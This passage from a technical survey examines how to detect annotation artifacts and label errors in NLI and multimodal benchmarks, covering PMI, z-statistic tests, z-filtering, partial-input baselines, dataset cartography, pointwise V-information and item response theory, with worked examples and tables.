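The next step would be to draw many random samples of 3,248 examples from the removed split and see whether the retained split's values fall outside the range of the samples' values. Each sample should have the same label mix as the retained split (1,110 entailments, 1,430 neutral examples and 708 contradictions). Otherwise C6 would still compare groups of different sizes within each label. The thresholds, the levels of text and the treatment of zero overlap would have to be fixed in advance, using examples outside both splits.

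For the other three datasets, the samples would have to come from the retained split. This would hardly work for MultiNLI, because its removed split has only 60 neutral examples, too few to compare phrase frequencies by label meaningfully. Someone would first have to run AFLite until it removed more examples.

Matching the sizes would show which components really differ between the splits, but not whether a difference means fewer artifacts. To test this, one could filter the same examples once with AFLite and once with the index, keeping the same number of examples and the same label mix each time. A hypothesis-only classifier trained separately on each selection would then show which method leaves fewer clues to the label. People who had not seen the results of either method could relabel a sample from each selection to check whether the harder one just has more wrong labels.

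## Scores for how far a word or part of the input gives away the label

Other scores start from p(label | word) instead of the raw counts in the label component of the Data Quality Index. This is the share of examples containing a word that have a given label, and Poliak and colleagues used it to find give-away words. The share means little for rare words, so these scores need a way to treat them. A broader approach is to train a model to predict the label from one part of the input, such as the hypothesis.

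### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues found their give-away words with pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))] = log₂ [p(label | word) / p(label)]

PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated. In a dataset with three equally common labels, a word that occurs with only one label has a PMI of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, with that label, which is the highest possible value. A word that occurs with the label 43.3% of the time has a PMI of 0.38 bits.

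Ranking words by PMI in a balanced dataset is the same as ranking them by p(label | word), because p(label) is constant. A misspelling that occurs once therefore gets 1.58 bits, as much as a word that occurs 50 times, always with the same label. PMI users usually set a minimum count to exclude such words, but PMI doesn't determine what the minimum should be.

### A significance test for single words

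Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the arbitrary cutoff with a statistical test. They make the strong assumption that in a task that tests language understanding, no single feature of the input should carry any information about the label. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. With three labels, every word should appear under each label a third of the time. "Amazing" occurs mostly in positive film reviews, which they regard as a fact about how people write reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can be negated or sarcastic and doesn't judge a review by it alone.

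To model how writers violate the condition, they imagine a person who draws examples from an unbiased source and throws some of them away. Suppose there are two labels, and whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" one, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Of every two examples with the word, the one with the favored label survives, and the other survives with probability 1 − r. The favored label's share among the survivors is therefore:

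P(label | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is one half if r is 0, two thirds if r is 0.5, and 1 if r is 1. The paper does not work out the case of three labels, but the same reasoning gives 1 / (3 − 2r). A share of 43.3% would then mean that the person rejects about 35% of the examples that combine the word with either of the other labels. Nobody writes examples this way, and Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles what biased writers produce.

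The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. Collecting more examples from the same writers leaves the imbalance as it was and only makes it easier to detect. The test statistic shows this:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the expected share (one third for SNLI) and n is the number of times the word occurs. A word that occurs 300 times, 43.3% of them with the same label, has a z of about 3.7, which would normally count as strong evidence. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing each of them at the 1% level would flag around 280 even if no word were really associated with a label. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% level by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold to a z of about 5.

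| Occurrences | z if the share is 43.3% | Lowest share that passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 76% |
| 300 | 3.7 | 47% |
| 3,000 | 11.6 | 38% |
| 30,000 | 36.7 | 35% |

The test does not flag the word with 300 occurrences, but it easily flags a word with the same share and 3,000 occurrences. On SNLI, it flags many more words than the earlier PMI rankings, including very common ones such as "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean towards entailment.

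These mild imbalances seem to affect models. For each label, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, then gave each word alone as input to a model trained on SNLI. The label's average probability was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, a one-word input is very unnatural, so the result may not hold for words in a sentence.

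A high z is evidence that an imbalance exists, but the imbalance may be too small to give away much about the label. If "nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions, its z is 10.2. A word that occurs 52,000 times and has one label in 38.5% of them has a z of 24.8, although using it to predict the label is hardly better than chance. The z score is therefore useful for deciding which words to look at, and p(label | word) for judging how much each one gives away. The test also treats every occurrence as independent, but one crowdworker may write the same phrase hundreds of times, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula implies.

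Dataset builders can apply the test while a dataset is still growing. Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) did this in *JAMP* for a Japanese NLI dataset about time expressions, which they generated from templates. They changed the vocabulary and templates until nearly every word fell below the threshold, whereas many words in an earlier temporal inference dataset were above it. This is much easier with templates than with crowdworkers, who choose their own words.

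Gardner and colleagues also analyzed small edits to existing examples. Under strong independence assumptions, they show that a word's imbalance disappears from the edited examples only if the edits change the label about half the time. If every edit flips the label but leaves the word in place, a word whose examples were 80% positive becomes one whose examples are 80% negative. In an edited set of yes/no reading questions, where the typical rate of label change was 43%, almost all words passed the test. In edited film reviews, where every edit flipped the label, the imbalances were about as large as before.

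### From words to a score for one example

The simplest way to score an example is to add up its words' PMI values for the recorded label. When the labels are balanced, computing this sum for each label ranks them in the same order as a Naive Bayes classifier, which treats words as independent clues. A high sum means the words together give the label away.

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, use z-statistics to make a yes-or-no decision instead. Their features are words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, word overlap, and the guess of a model that sees only the hypothesis. They count premise words and hypothesis words separately. The procedure, z-filtering, builds a new dataset from a pool of candidates:

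1. Calculate z for every feature and label among the examples accepted so far.
2. For each label, list the 20 features with the highest z.
3. Take a batch of candidates and reject each one that has a feature on the list for its own label.
4. Accept the rest, and repeat until no candidates are left.

If "nobody" is on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects "Nobody is climbing" with the label contradiction. It accepts the same sentence with the label entailment if none of the sentence's features is on the entailment list. Accepting it is reasonable if the label is right, because the example makes "nobody" a weaker clue. But if the label is wrong, the filter accepts the example because of the mistake, and no statistic based on recorded labels can distinguish the two cases.

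The filter also removes most of SNLI, keeping only 127,000 of its 549,000 training examples. A model trained on this subset scores 84.9% on the ordinary test set and 80.5% on Gururangan and colleagues' Hard examples, compared with 90.5% and 80.3% for a model trained on the full data. Keeping the Hard score steady with about a quarter of the data may be an achievement, but the comparison doesn't include a random subset of the same size.

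Wu and colleagues raised the score on Hard examples to 82.8% by adding filtered examples from a text generator that they had trained to avoid the listed features. The same approach with MultiNLI raised accuracy from 54.4% to 67.7% on HANS, the test set where shortcuts lead to wrong answers.

The highest z in the resulting version of SNLI is about 17, down from 436. The top features for each label are all still far above the threshold of 5, and their z values are almost the same, as expected from a filter that always holds back whichever features are currently highest. They now include "politician" and "green suit", which look more like side effects of the filter than writers' habits.

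### Which correlations are spurious?

Calculating the z-statistic requires an expected share, p₀, and much of the later dispute is in effect about its value. Gardner and colleagues set it to one third because they assume that no word should predict a label. The formula would also work with a different p₀ for each word, but someone would then have to choose those values, for example by deciding how often "not" should occur in contradictions.

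#### Predicting the label and affecting it

Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the assumption treats very different words alike. In reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" usually doesn't change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation for "pizza" would also disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

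A word can also affect the label without predicting it. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, positive reviews say that the food was delicious or wasn't disappointing, and negative reviews say that it was disappointing or wasn't delicious. If 10% of the reviews under each label use negation, "wasn't" doesn't predict the label, even though adding it to a sentence reverses the label. Reviews with words like "delicious", however, are positive 90% of the time. Both kinds of word would be uninformative only if exactly half of the reviews under each label used negation. Ordinary text almost never has this balance, so Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations matter.

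The best reply is that Gardner and colleagues are describing what a test should measure, and a test may differ from ordinary text. They accept that a system for sorting film reviews should use the word "amazing". But a test that a model can pass by spotting "amazing" is a poor way to find out whether the model can combine words into a meaning, whatever explains the correlation. Eisenstein also agrees that a word has to be correlated with the label to be a spurious clue. A high z is therefore a sensible reason to look at a word, even if it does not prove that the word is a spurious clue.

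#### Too little balance and too much

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that removing correlations has no natural stopping point. In one of their toy datasets, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once under each label, so its z is zero. But a model can still memorize the four phrases, and it will then misclassify "not very good" because that phrase contains "very good".

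Balancing pairs of words as well would fix this, but it can also leave a model with nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the problem with the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Only the two inputs together predict the output, so if every pair appears equally often with each output, the data contains no pattern to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document would have the same effect on a text dataset.

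They also doubt that complete balance is desirable. When asked who the president is, people assume the question is about the present. They also expect someone who receives a gift to be happy. Such assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would be worse at language understanding.

This objection is more convincing for training data than for test data. A model can learn about gifts from other text even if guessing from the word "gift" earns it no credit on a test set. Gardner and colleagues' assumption also covers only single words, so a model can still learn the exclusive-or function from data that satisfies it. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalize. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want to discourage.

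#### Irrelevant and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the difference between "pizza" and "amazing" more precise with two probabilities:

- **Necessity:** the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- **Sufficiency:** the probability that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question.

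A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Another example pairs a premise about a sum that compounds over time with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and is labeled contradiction. The word "not" is necessary here, because nobody could tell the label without it, but it is not sufficient, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious but want models to ignore only the name.

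They tested the difference on MultiNLI, using two exclamation marks as an irrelevant feature and word overlap as a necessary one. In each case they balanced the labels, trained a model on examples with one value of the feature and tested it on examples with the other. The exclamation marks made little difference. Models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in the training data. Recognizing the low-overlap entailments requires other knowledge, such as that a person who lives in northern Canada stays in a cold place. Balancing the labels therefore does not guarantee that a model will do equally well on examples with and without a feature.

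The distinction is hard to apply at scale, since estimating either probability requires people to label altered versions of many examples. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that crowdworkers tend to negate the premise when they need a contradiction, so the correlation between "not" and the contradiction label is partly legitimate and partly a result of this habit. A z-statistic measures both together. One could perhaps estimate a fairer p₀ from sentence pairs that people found in existing text and labeled afterwards, instead of pairs they wrote on request.

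The choice of definition hardly matters for "cat" and "sleeping", since neither word is particularly associated with contradiction. It matters a great deal for negation and word overlap, which are among the strongest clues to the label in NLI datasets.

### Guessing from part of the input

A partial-input baseline can pick up clues that no list of words contains, such as unusual phrasing. Scoring single examples with it requires predictions from a model that was not trained on those examples, because a model can memorize its training data. Wu and colleagues trained their hypothesis-only model on the same dataset that they then filtered, and its z of about 430 implies that roughly 80% of its guesses were right. Comparable models reach only 70% to 72% on SNLI examples they were not trained on, and memorization probably explains the difference.

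Cross-validation gives every example a score from a model that never trained on it. One divides the dataset into, say, five parts, trains a model on the partial inputs of four parts, and records the probability it gives to the dataset's label for each example in the fifth. One then repeats this with a new model for each of the other parts.

The probability a model assigns to the correct label is more informative than whether its guess was right. Suppose the hypothesis gives away the label for half of the examples, and a hypothesis-only model guesses at random among three labels for the rest. Its accuracy is 67%, and a quarter of its correct answers are luck. Gururangan and colleagues split examples into Easy and Hard by whether the guess was right, which puts all of those lucky guesses among the Easy ones.

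#### Visual questions without the image

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, apply cross-validation to questions about images and videos. They train the language model Qwen2-7B on the text of the questions and answer options, without the images or videos. They also score the model before this training, to separate what it could already answer from what it learned from the other test questions.

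| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions selected because they need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (expert-level questions from many subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

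The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates, and some of the patterns are easy to see. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

On MMMU, training on other questions hardly helps, but GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, probably by relying on general knowledge. The training result depends somewhat on the measure, since Qwen2-7B gains 5.4 points if one counts correct answers instead of averaging probabilities.

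Brown and colleagues therefore offer two scores for each question. The first is the probability of the right answer after training, which is high if the question is answerable without the image for any reason. The second subtracts the probability before training, so it is high only if other test questions give the answer away. A question about the height of a refrigerator might score high on the first and near zero on the second. The choice of score depends on whether the designer objects to every question that is answerable without the image or only to those that other test questions give away.

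To check that such patterns matter, they compared targeted removal with random removal. Hand-written filters based on answer statistics removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. For a model fine-tuned on similar questions, this raised the advantage of seeing the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing as many questions at random left it at 12.4. Automatic removal based on cross-validated scores raised it to 14.1 to 14.7 points. On MMMU, removal by score did no better than random removal. The evaluation of the Data Quality Index lacked a size-matched random control of this kind.

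Scores for individual questions are less stable than the totals. Brown and colleagues also tried a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on hand-made features such as the typical size of an object. It selected largely different questions for removal than the language model did, and the ranking of questions changed substantially with the choice of language model. Scores also depend on how the questions are divided into the five parts, because a model can learn facts about a scene if questions about it fall into different parts. Keeping each scene in one part lowered the random forest's score from 43.0 to 38.8, but the language model's gain only from 17.9 to 17.0.

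#### Answer options without the question

In multiple-choice tests, the options alone can reveal the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained on the benchmark's training set if it had one, and otherwise on half of the test questions, evaluating on the other half. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score the model covered.

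| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options only | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

The most surprising case is GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation for a text. Its makers selected the subset partly to lower the accuracy that models reach without the question, but they measured that accuracy by prompting models, without training them on the options. When models are trained on the options, GoldenSwag's options give away more than HellaSwag's, because the filtering left in clues that models can learn from training. MMMU-Pro may have a similar problem, since its makers began by removing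 MMMU questions that language models could answer from the text.

Using language models to write questions and answer options may be making the problem worse. The model's advantage over chance was 14 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, and 31 points on MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options to bring the number to ten. MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in other ways, so this is only suggestive. But the model scored 61% on a version of MMLU in which a language model had written all of the questions and options.

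As with the hypotheses about sentience, some of this success may come from knowledge rather than artifacts. TruthfulQA's answers are often complete statements, so a model can recognize a common misconception without knowing the question. Style clearly contributes too, because Namjoo and colleagues' classifier used six surface features to separate right from wrong answers with accuracy well above chance.

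### Examples written by language models

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) tested whether models write cleaner examples than crowdworkers. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, all released in 2023, a third of SNLI's training captions and the instructions its crowdworkers had received. A hypothesis-only classifier reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the model-written datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written SNLI examples. Ten words were enough for a simple classifier to exceed 60% on the model-written data, but ten words barely helped on SNLI.

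The table shows some of the give-away words. Each of the four datasets has 133,629 training examples, so the counts are comparable. PMI and z are calculated from the published shares.

| Word | Writer | Label | Occurrences | p(label given word) | PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Crowdworkers | Contradiction | 592 | 93% | 1.48 | 31 |
| sleeping | Crowdworkers | Contradiction | 1,747 | 84% | 1.33 | 45 |
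| swimming | GPT-4 | Contradiction | 16,281 | 92% | 1.46 | 159 |
| There | Mistral | Entailment | 16,707 | 99% | 1.57 | 180 |
| Someone | Llama 2 | Neutral | 4,092 | 100% | 1.58 | 90 |

"Nobody" and "swimming" have almost the same PMI, but "swimming" is 27 times as common. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, enough for about one in five of its contradictions. Crowdworkers also reuse stock scenes, but thousands of people use a wider range of scenes than one model does.

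Some of the words, including "there", "outdoors" and "catch", come from the sample answers in the instructions. Each of these three gives away the matching label in at least one model's dataset. Proebsting and Poliak note that language models often copy features of the examples in a prompt. This makes it a little more plausible that the same sample answers also primed the crowdworkers.

A classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. It seems likely that human writers and GPT-4 follow the same easy recipes, such as writing a general statement for entailment, and that GPT-4 follows them more consistently. GPT-4 may have seen SNLI during its training, but that seems a less likely explanation because its hypotheses share few words with the human ones for the same captions.

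Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. A check of the labels alone would therefore have made GPT-4's dataset look slightly better than SNLI, even though its artifacts were much stronger.

### Why a correct guess does not prove that models cheat

A high partial-input score means that a model could answer without using the rest of the input. It doesn't show that a model given the whole input ignores the rest, since that model might use information the partial-input model never received.

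Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They chose 300 SNLI examples that simple models had answered correctly, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and changed each premise so that the same hypothesis got a different label. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. In one example, the original premise has a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is on an ox in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

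RoBERTa, trained on the full examples of ordinary SNLI, predicted the new label in about 73% of cases on average. Its accuracy was highest when a contradiction became an entailment (90%) and lowest when a neutral example became an entailment (42%). In the other four directions it was 76% to 78%. The model clearly uses the premise, but it may still rely on the hypothesis when that contains added detail that usually signals neutral. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a partial-input baseline is a warning sign but cannot prove that models ignore the context.

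Their result comes from one model and two related datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the idea to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that models given the full input may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data. Chandak and colleagues caution that a model that sees both the question and the options may not use the patterns they found.

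A low score can also mislead. A hypothesis-only model is not given the premise, so it cannot detect clues that depend on both halves of an example, such as word overlap. An entailed hypothesis that repeats most of the premise could therefore get a low partial-input score, even though a model could label it correctly just by counting shared words.

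## Scores for how difficult an example is

A model that sees the whole example can use clues that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, as well as the clues available to a hypothesis-only model. If this model predicts the recorded label easily, the example may contain an artifact, or it may be easy to understand.

Researchers commonly score an example's difficulty in one of three ways. Dataset cartography and pointwise V-information (PVI) use the probability that a trained model gives to the recorded label, while item response theory uses the right and wrong answers of many models. All three treat the recorded label as correct, so an example with a wrong label looks difficult.

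### Confidence and variability during training

A model usually goes through its training data several times, and each pass is an epoch. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, noted the probability that a model gave to each example's recorded label after every epoch. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. With E epochs, and p_e for the probability after epoch e:

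confidence = (1/E) × Σ p_e

variability = √[(1/E) × Σ (p_e − confidence)²]

These invented values show the typical patterns:

| Example | Probability of the recorded label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody is climbing", labeled contradiction | 0.90, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| "The man is using a rope", wrongly labeled entailment | 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
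| An example with unstable predictions | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues call the first kind of example easy-to-learn, the second hard-to-learn and the third ambiguous. Most SNLI examples are easy-to-learn for RoBERTa. "Ambiguous" describes only the model's predictions, so a person may find such an example clear.

Confidence also limits variability, which cannot exceed √(confidence × (1 − confidence)). The limit is 0.5 for a confidence of 0.5, but only 0.22 for a confidence of 0.05. Highly variable examples therefore have middling confidence.

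To see how wrong labels affect an example's scores, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, all of them easy-to-learn, and retrained the model. Confidence in the flipped examples fell. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, while one using only variability did much worse.

Real mistakes are probably harder to detect than flipped labels on clear examples. On SNLI, the classifier flagged about 15,000 of some 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones without seeing the recorded labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. At these rates, the classifier would catch about 11,400 problematic examples and miss about 19,400 among the roughly 485,000 it didn't flag. The estimate of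 missed examples is very rough because it is based on only two of the 50 unflagged examples.

### Bits gained from the input

A probability of 0.5 for the right label is impressive if there are ten labels, but no better than chance if there are two. PVI corrects for this by comparing a model's prediction with what it would guess without any input. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define it as:

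PVI = log₂ p(label | input) − log₂ p(label | empty input)

The V in PVI stands for a family of models, such as all the models that could result from training the language model BERT further. To calculate PVI, researchers train one copy of BERT on the inputs and labels and another on the same labels with empty inputs, then compare the two copies' predictions on examples that neither has seen. PVI is similar to the PMI between a word and a label, but it uses a model's predictions instead of counts.

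SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so the copy without input gives each a probability of about one third. If the copy with input gives 98% to the recorded label, the PVI is log₂ 0.98 − log₂ 0.333, or about 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. A PVI of zero means the input did not help, and a negative PVI means the model would have done better without it.

One SNLI premise describes a laughing woman in a colorful outfit. The hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing", and the recorded label, entailment, is clearly wrong. BERT's PVI for this example is −7.90, so it must have given entailment a probability of only about 0.14%, since log₂ 0.0014 is about −9.5 and subtracting log₂ 0.333 adds 1.6.

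The example is among the ten with the lowest PVI in SNLI's test set. Here are five of the ten, with the probabilities worked out in the same way:

| Premise, in brief | Hypothesis | Recorded label | PVI | Probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women enjoying table tennis | "Women are playing ping pong." | Entailment | −8.71 | 0.08% |
| Two skateboarders racing | "Two snowboarders race." | Entailment | −8.09 | 0.12% |
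| A woman laughing | "The woman is not laughing." | Entailment | −7.90 | 0.14% |
| A man in a black bandanna | "The bandana is expensive." | Contradiction | −7.69 | 0.16% |
| Two girls kissing a man on the cheeks | "Two girls kiss." | Contradiction | −7.58 | 0.17% |

The example with the lowest score in the table is labeled correctly, since table tennis and ping pong are the same game. The next three labels are wrong. The last is debatable, because "Two girls kiss" could mean that they kiss each other. A low PVI is therefore a good reason to check an example, but it can't be used to tell whether the label or the model is wrong.

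Wrong labels also distort the average PVI, which Ethayarajh and colleagues use to compare whole datasets. Suppose a model assigns 98% probability to every correct label and 2% to every wrong one, so their PVIs are 1.55 and −4.06 bits. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the average falls from 1.55 to 1.27 bits, and the dataset looks harder even though its content is the same.

### Many models instead of one

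Item response theory comes from the design of exams for people. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, proposed it for language test sets and fitted it to human answers. In later work, the test takers are usually models. The two-parameter version is:

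P(model m answers example i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i × (θ_m − b_i)))

Here θ_m is the model's ability, b_i is the example's difficulty and a_i is its discrimination, which determines how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. For an example with a difficulty of zero, the formula gives these chances:

| Discrimination | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
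|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| −1.5 | 82% | 50% | 18% |

In the last row, weak models do better than strong ones. This negative discrimination suggests a wrong label. A teacher should check the answer key for the same reason when the best students in a class miss an exam question and the weakest get it right.

*β³-IRT* (2019) found that most examples with negative discrimination were mislabeled in artificial data with some wrong labels. When the data had no wrong labels, the model inferred no negative discrimination. The survey *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) cites evidence that negative discrimination correlates with annotation errors. But according to *β³-IRT*, the method works only if the classifiers' training data contains very few wrong labels. Otherwise the better classifiers may learn the mistakes.

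The sign of the discrimination also depends on an assumption. Reversing the signs of every ability, difficulty and discrimination leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so calling the high end of the scale "able" requires assuming that most of the recorded labels are right.

Some versions don't allow negative values. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted a version with only positive discrimination to the answers of 102 language models. They found that many low-discrimination questions were mislabeled. Their method gives each new model the questions that should reveal most about its ability, using this measure of information:

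information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the model's estimated chance of success. Because the formula squares discrimination, the method rarely selects questions with low discrimination. Among 100 questions from MMLU, it included an average of 0.01 with known label errors, compared with 0.75 in a random selection.

Researchers now often use item response theory to test models with fewer questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted it to 192 models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score.

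### What ties difficulty to artifacts

A difficulty score doesn't show which part of an example makes it easy. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked into this by altering the inputs and retraining BERT on each altered version. The table gives the average PVI in bits for SNLI examples with each label.

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Words in random order | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
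| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The hypothesis alone provides about half as many bits as the full example, which agrees with the earlier hypothesis-only results. The premise alone provides practically none, as expected, since each premise comes with hypotheses for all three labels.

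Shuffling the words removes less than a tenth of the bits of information, so BERT hardly needs word order to do well on SNLI. This is weaker evidence of artifacts, because a person who saw the jumbled words of both sentences could often guess the relation between them too.

The last row probably overstates the effect of shared words. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced all the other words with a marker, so the input still showed each sentence's length, which is also a clue to the label.

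They also deleted individual words from the inputs and measured how much worse the predictions became. This recovered many of the give-away words that Gururangan and colleagues had found by counting, including "cat" as a sign of contradiction. In a dataset of online posts labeled hate speech, offensive or neither, just 50 potentially offensive words provided 0.49 of the 0.72 bits that the full text provided. Such words are partly legitimate clues, like "amazing" in film reviews, but a model could do well on this dataset while missing subtler hate speech.

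#### Fewer give-away words among "ambiguous" examples

Gardner and colleagues took the SNLI examples that cartography classes as ambiguous, balanced the labels, and calculated the z-statistic for every word. They did the same with a random sample of equal size from the whole training set. The equal sizes matter because z grows with the number of occurrences. Far fewer words passed the threshold among the ambiguous examples, and this held for mildly unbalanced words as well as for extreme ones like "nobody".

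This is good evidence that difficulty and artifacts are related in SNLI. Part of the relation is almost automatic. A model learns a strong clue early and then keeps predicting the matching label, so examples with such a clue have high confidence and low variability and fall outside the ambiguous group.

However, wrong labels could produce the same result. Suppose 80% of the examples containing a word are labeled as contradictions. If half of their labels were replaced with random choices from the three labels, that share would fall to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 33%, or about 57%. The z-statistic would improve and the examples would become harder to predict, even though the dataset had become worse. Finding out how much wrong labels contribute would require relabeling a sample of the ambiguous examples.

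### Why a hard example may not be a good one

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) divides hard examples into those that are mislabeled, those from outside the distribution of the rest, and those that are merely atypical. For language tasks, it also helps to separate subtle examples from ambiguous ones, because they call for different remedies:

| Cause | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
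| Subtle | People pelting each other with tomatoes entails a food fight | Keep it |
| Ambiguous | A man speaking at a podium may or may not be giving a speech | Clarify it, or record how people disagree |
| Mislabeled | A laughing woman supposedly entails "The woman is not laughing" | Correct the label |
| Unlike the rest | A chess position in notation among ordinary photo captions | Depends on what the benchmark should cover |

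All of these could have low confidence and a low PVI. Conversely, an example can be easy without any artifact, because a good model can label it correctly from the meaning of both sentences.

One could try to separate the two kinds of easy example by calculating PVI twice, once for the full input and once for the hypothesis alone. If both scores are high, the hypothesis alone is probably enough to predict the label. If only the full-input score is high, the model needed the premise. But Ethayarajh and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference for a single example, because each model is trained to do well on the whole dataset. In their results, one example has a higher PVI after its words are shuffled.

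#### Where people disagree

Some examples that are difficult for models also divide human annotators. In SNLI's development set, where each example has five human labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that annotators agreed much more often on high-confidence examples than on low-confidence ones. Once confidence was known, variability, which is high in the "ambiguous" group, added little information about agreement. Ethayarajh and colleagues likewise found that average PVI was higher for examples on which more annotators had agreed.

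These comparisons probably miss some of the most ambiguous examples, because the development set leaves out those without a majority label. With only five votes, the majority label can also differ from the one most people would choose. Suppose 60% of people would call an example neutral and the other 40% would call it an entailment. Neutral would win only 68% of the time. In the remaining cases the recorded label would be entailment, and a model that predicted neutral would be marked wrong even though most people would agree with it.

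#### Half of the apparent errors

A small share of wrong labels can account for many of a good model's apparent errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and a model is right 95% of the time. On average, it makes 47.5 real errors on the 950 correctly labeled examples. It also gives 47.5 right answers on the 50 mislabeled examples, and each counts as an error. Half of its apparent errors therefore come from the labels.

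| Model's real accuracy | Real errors | Right answers marked wrong | Share due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
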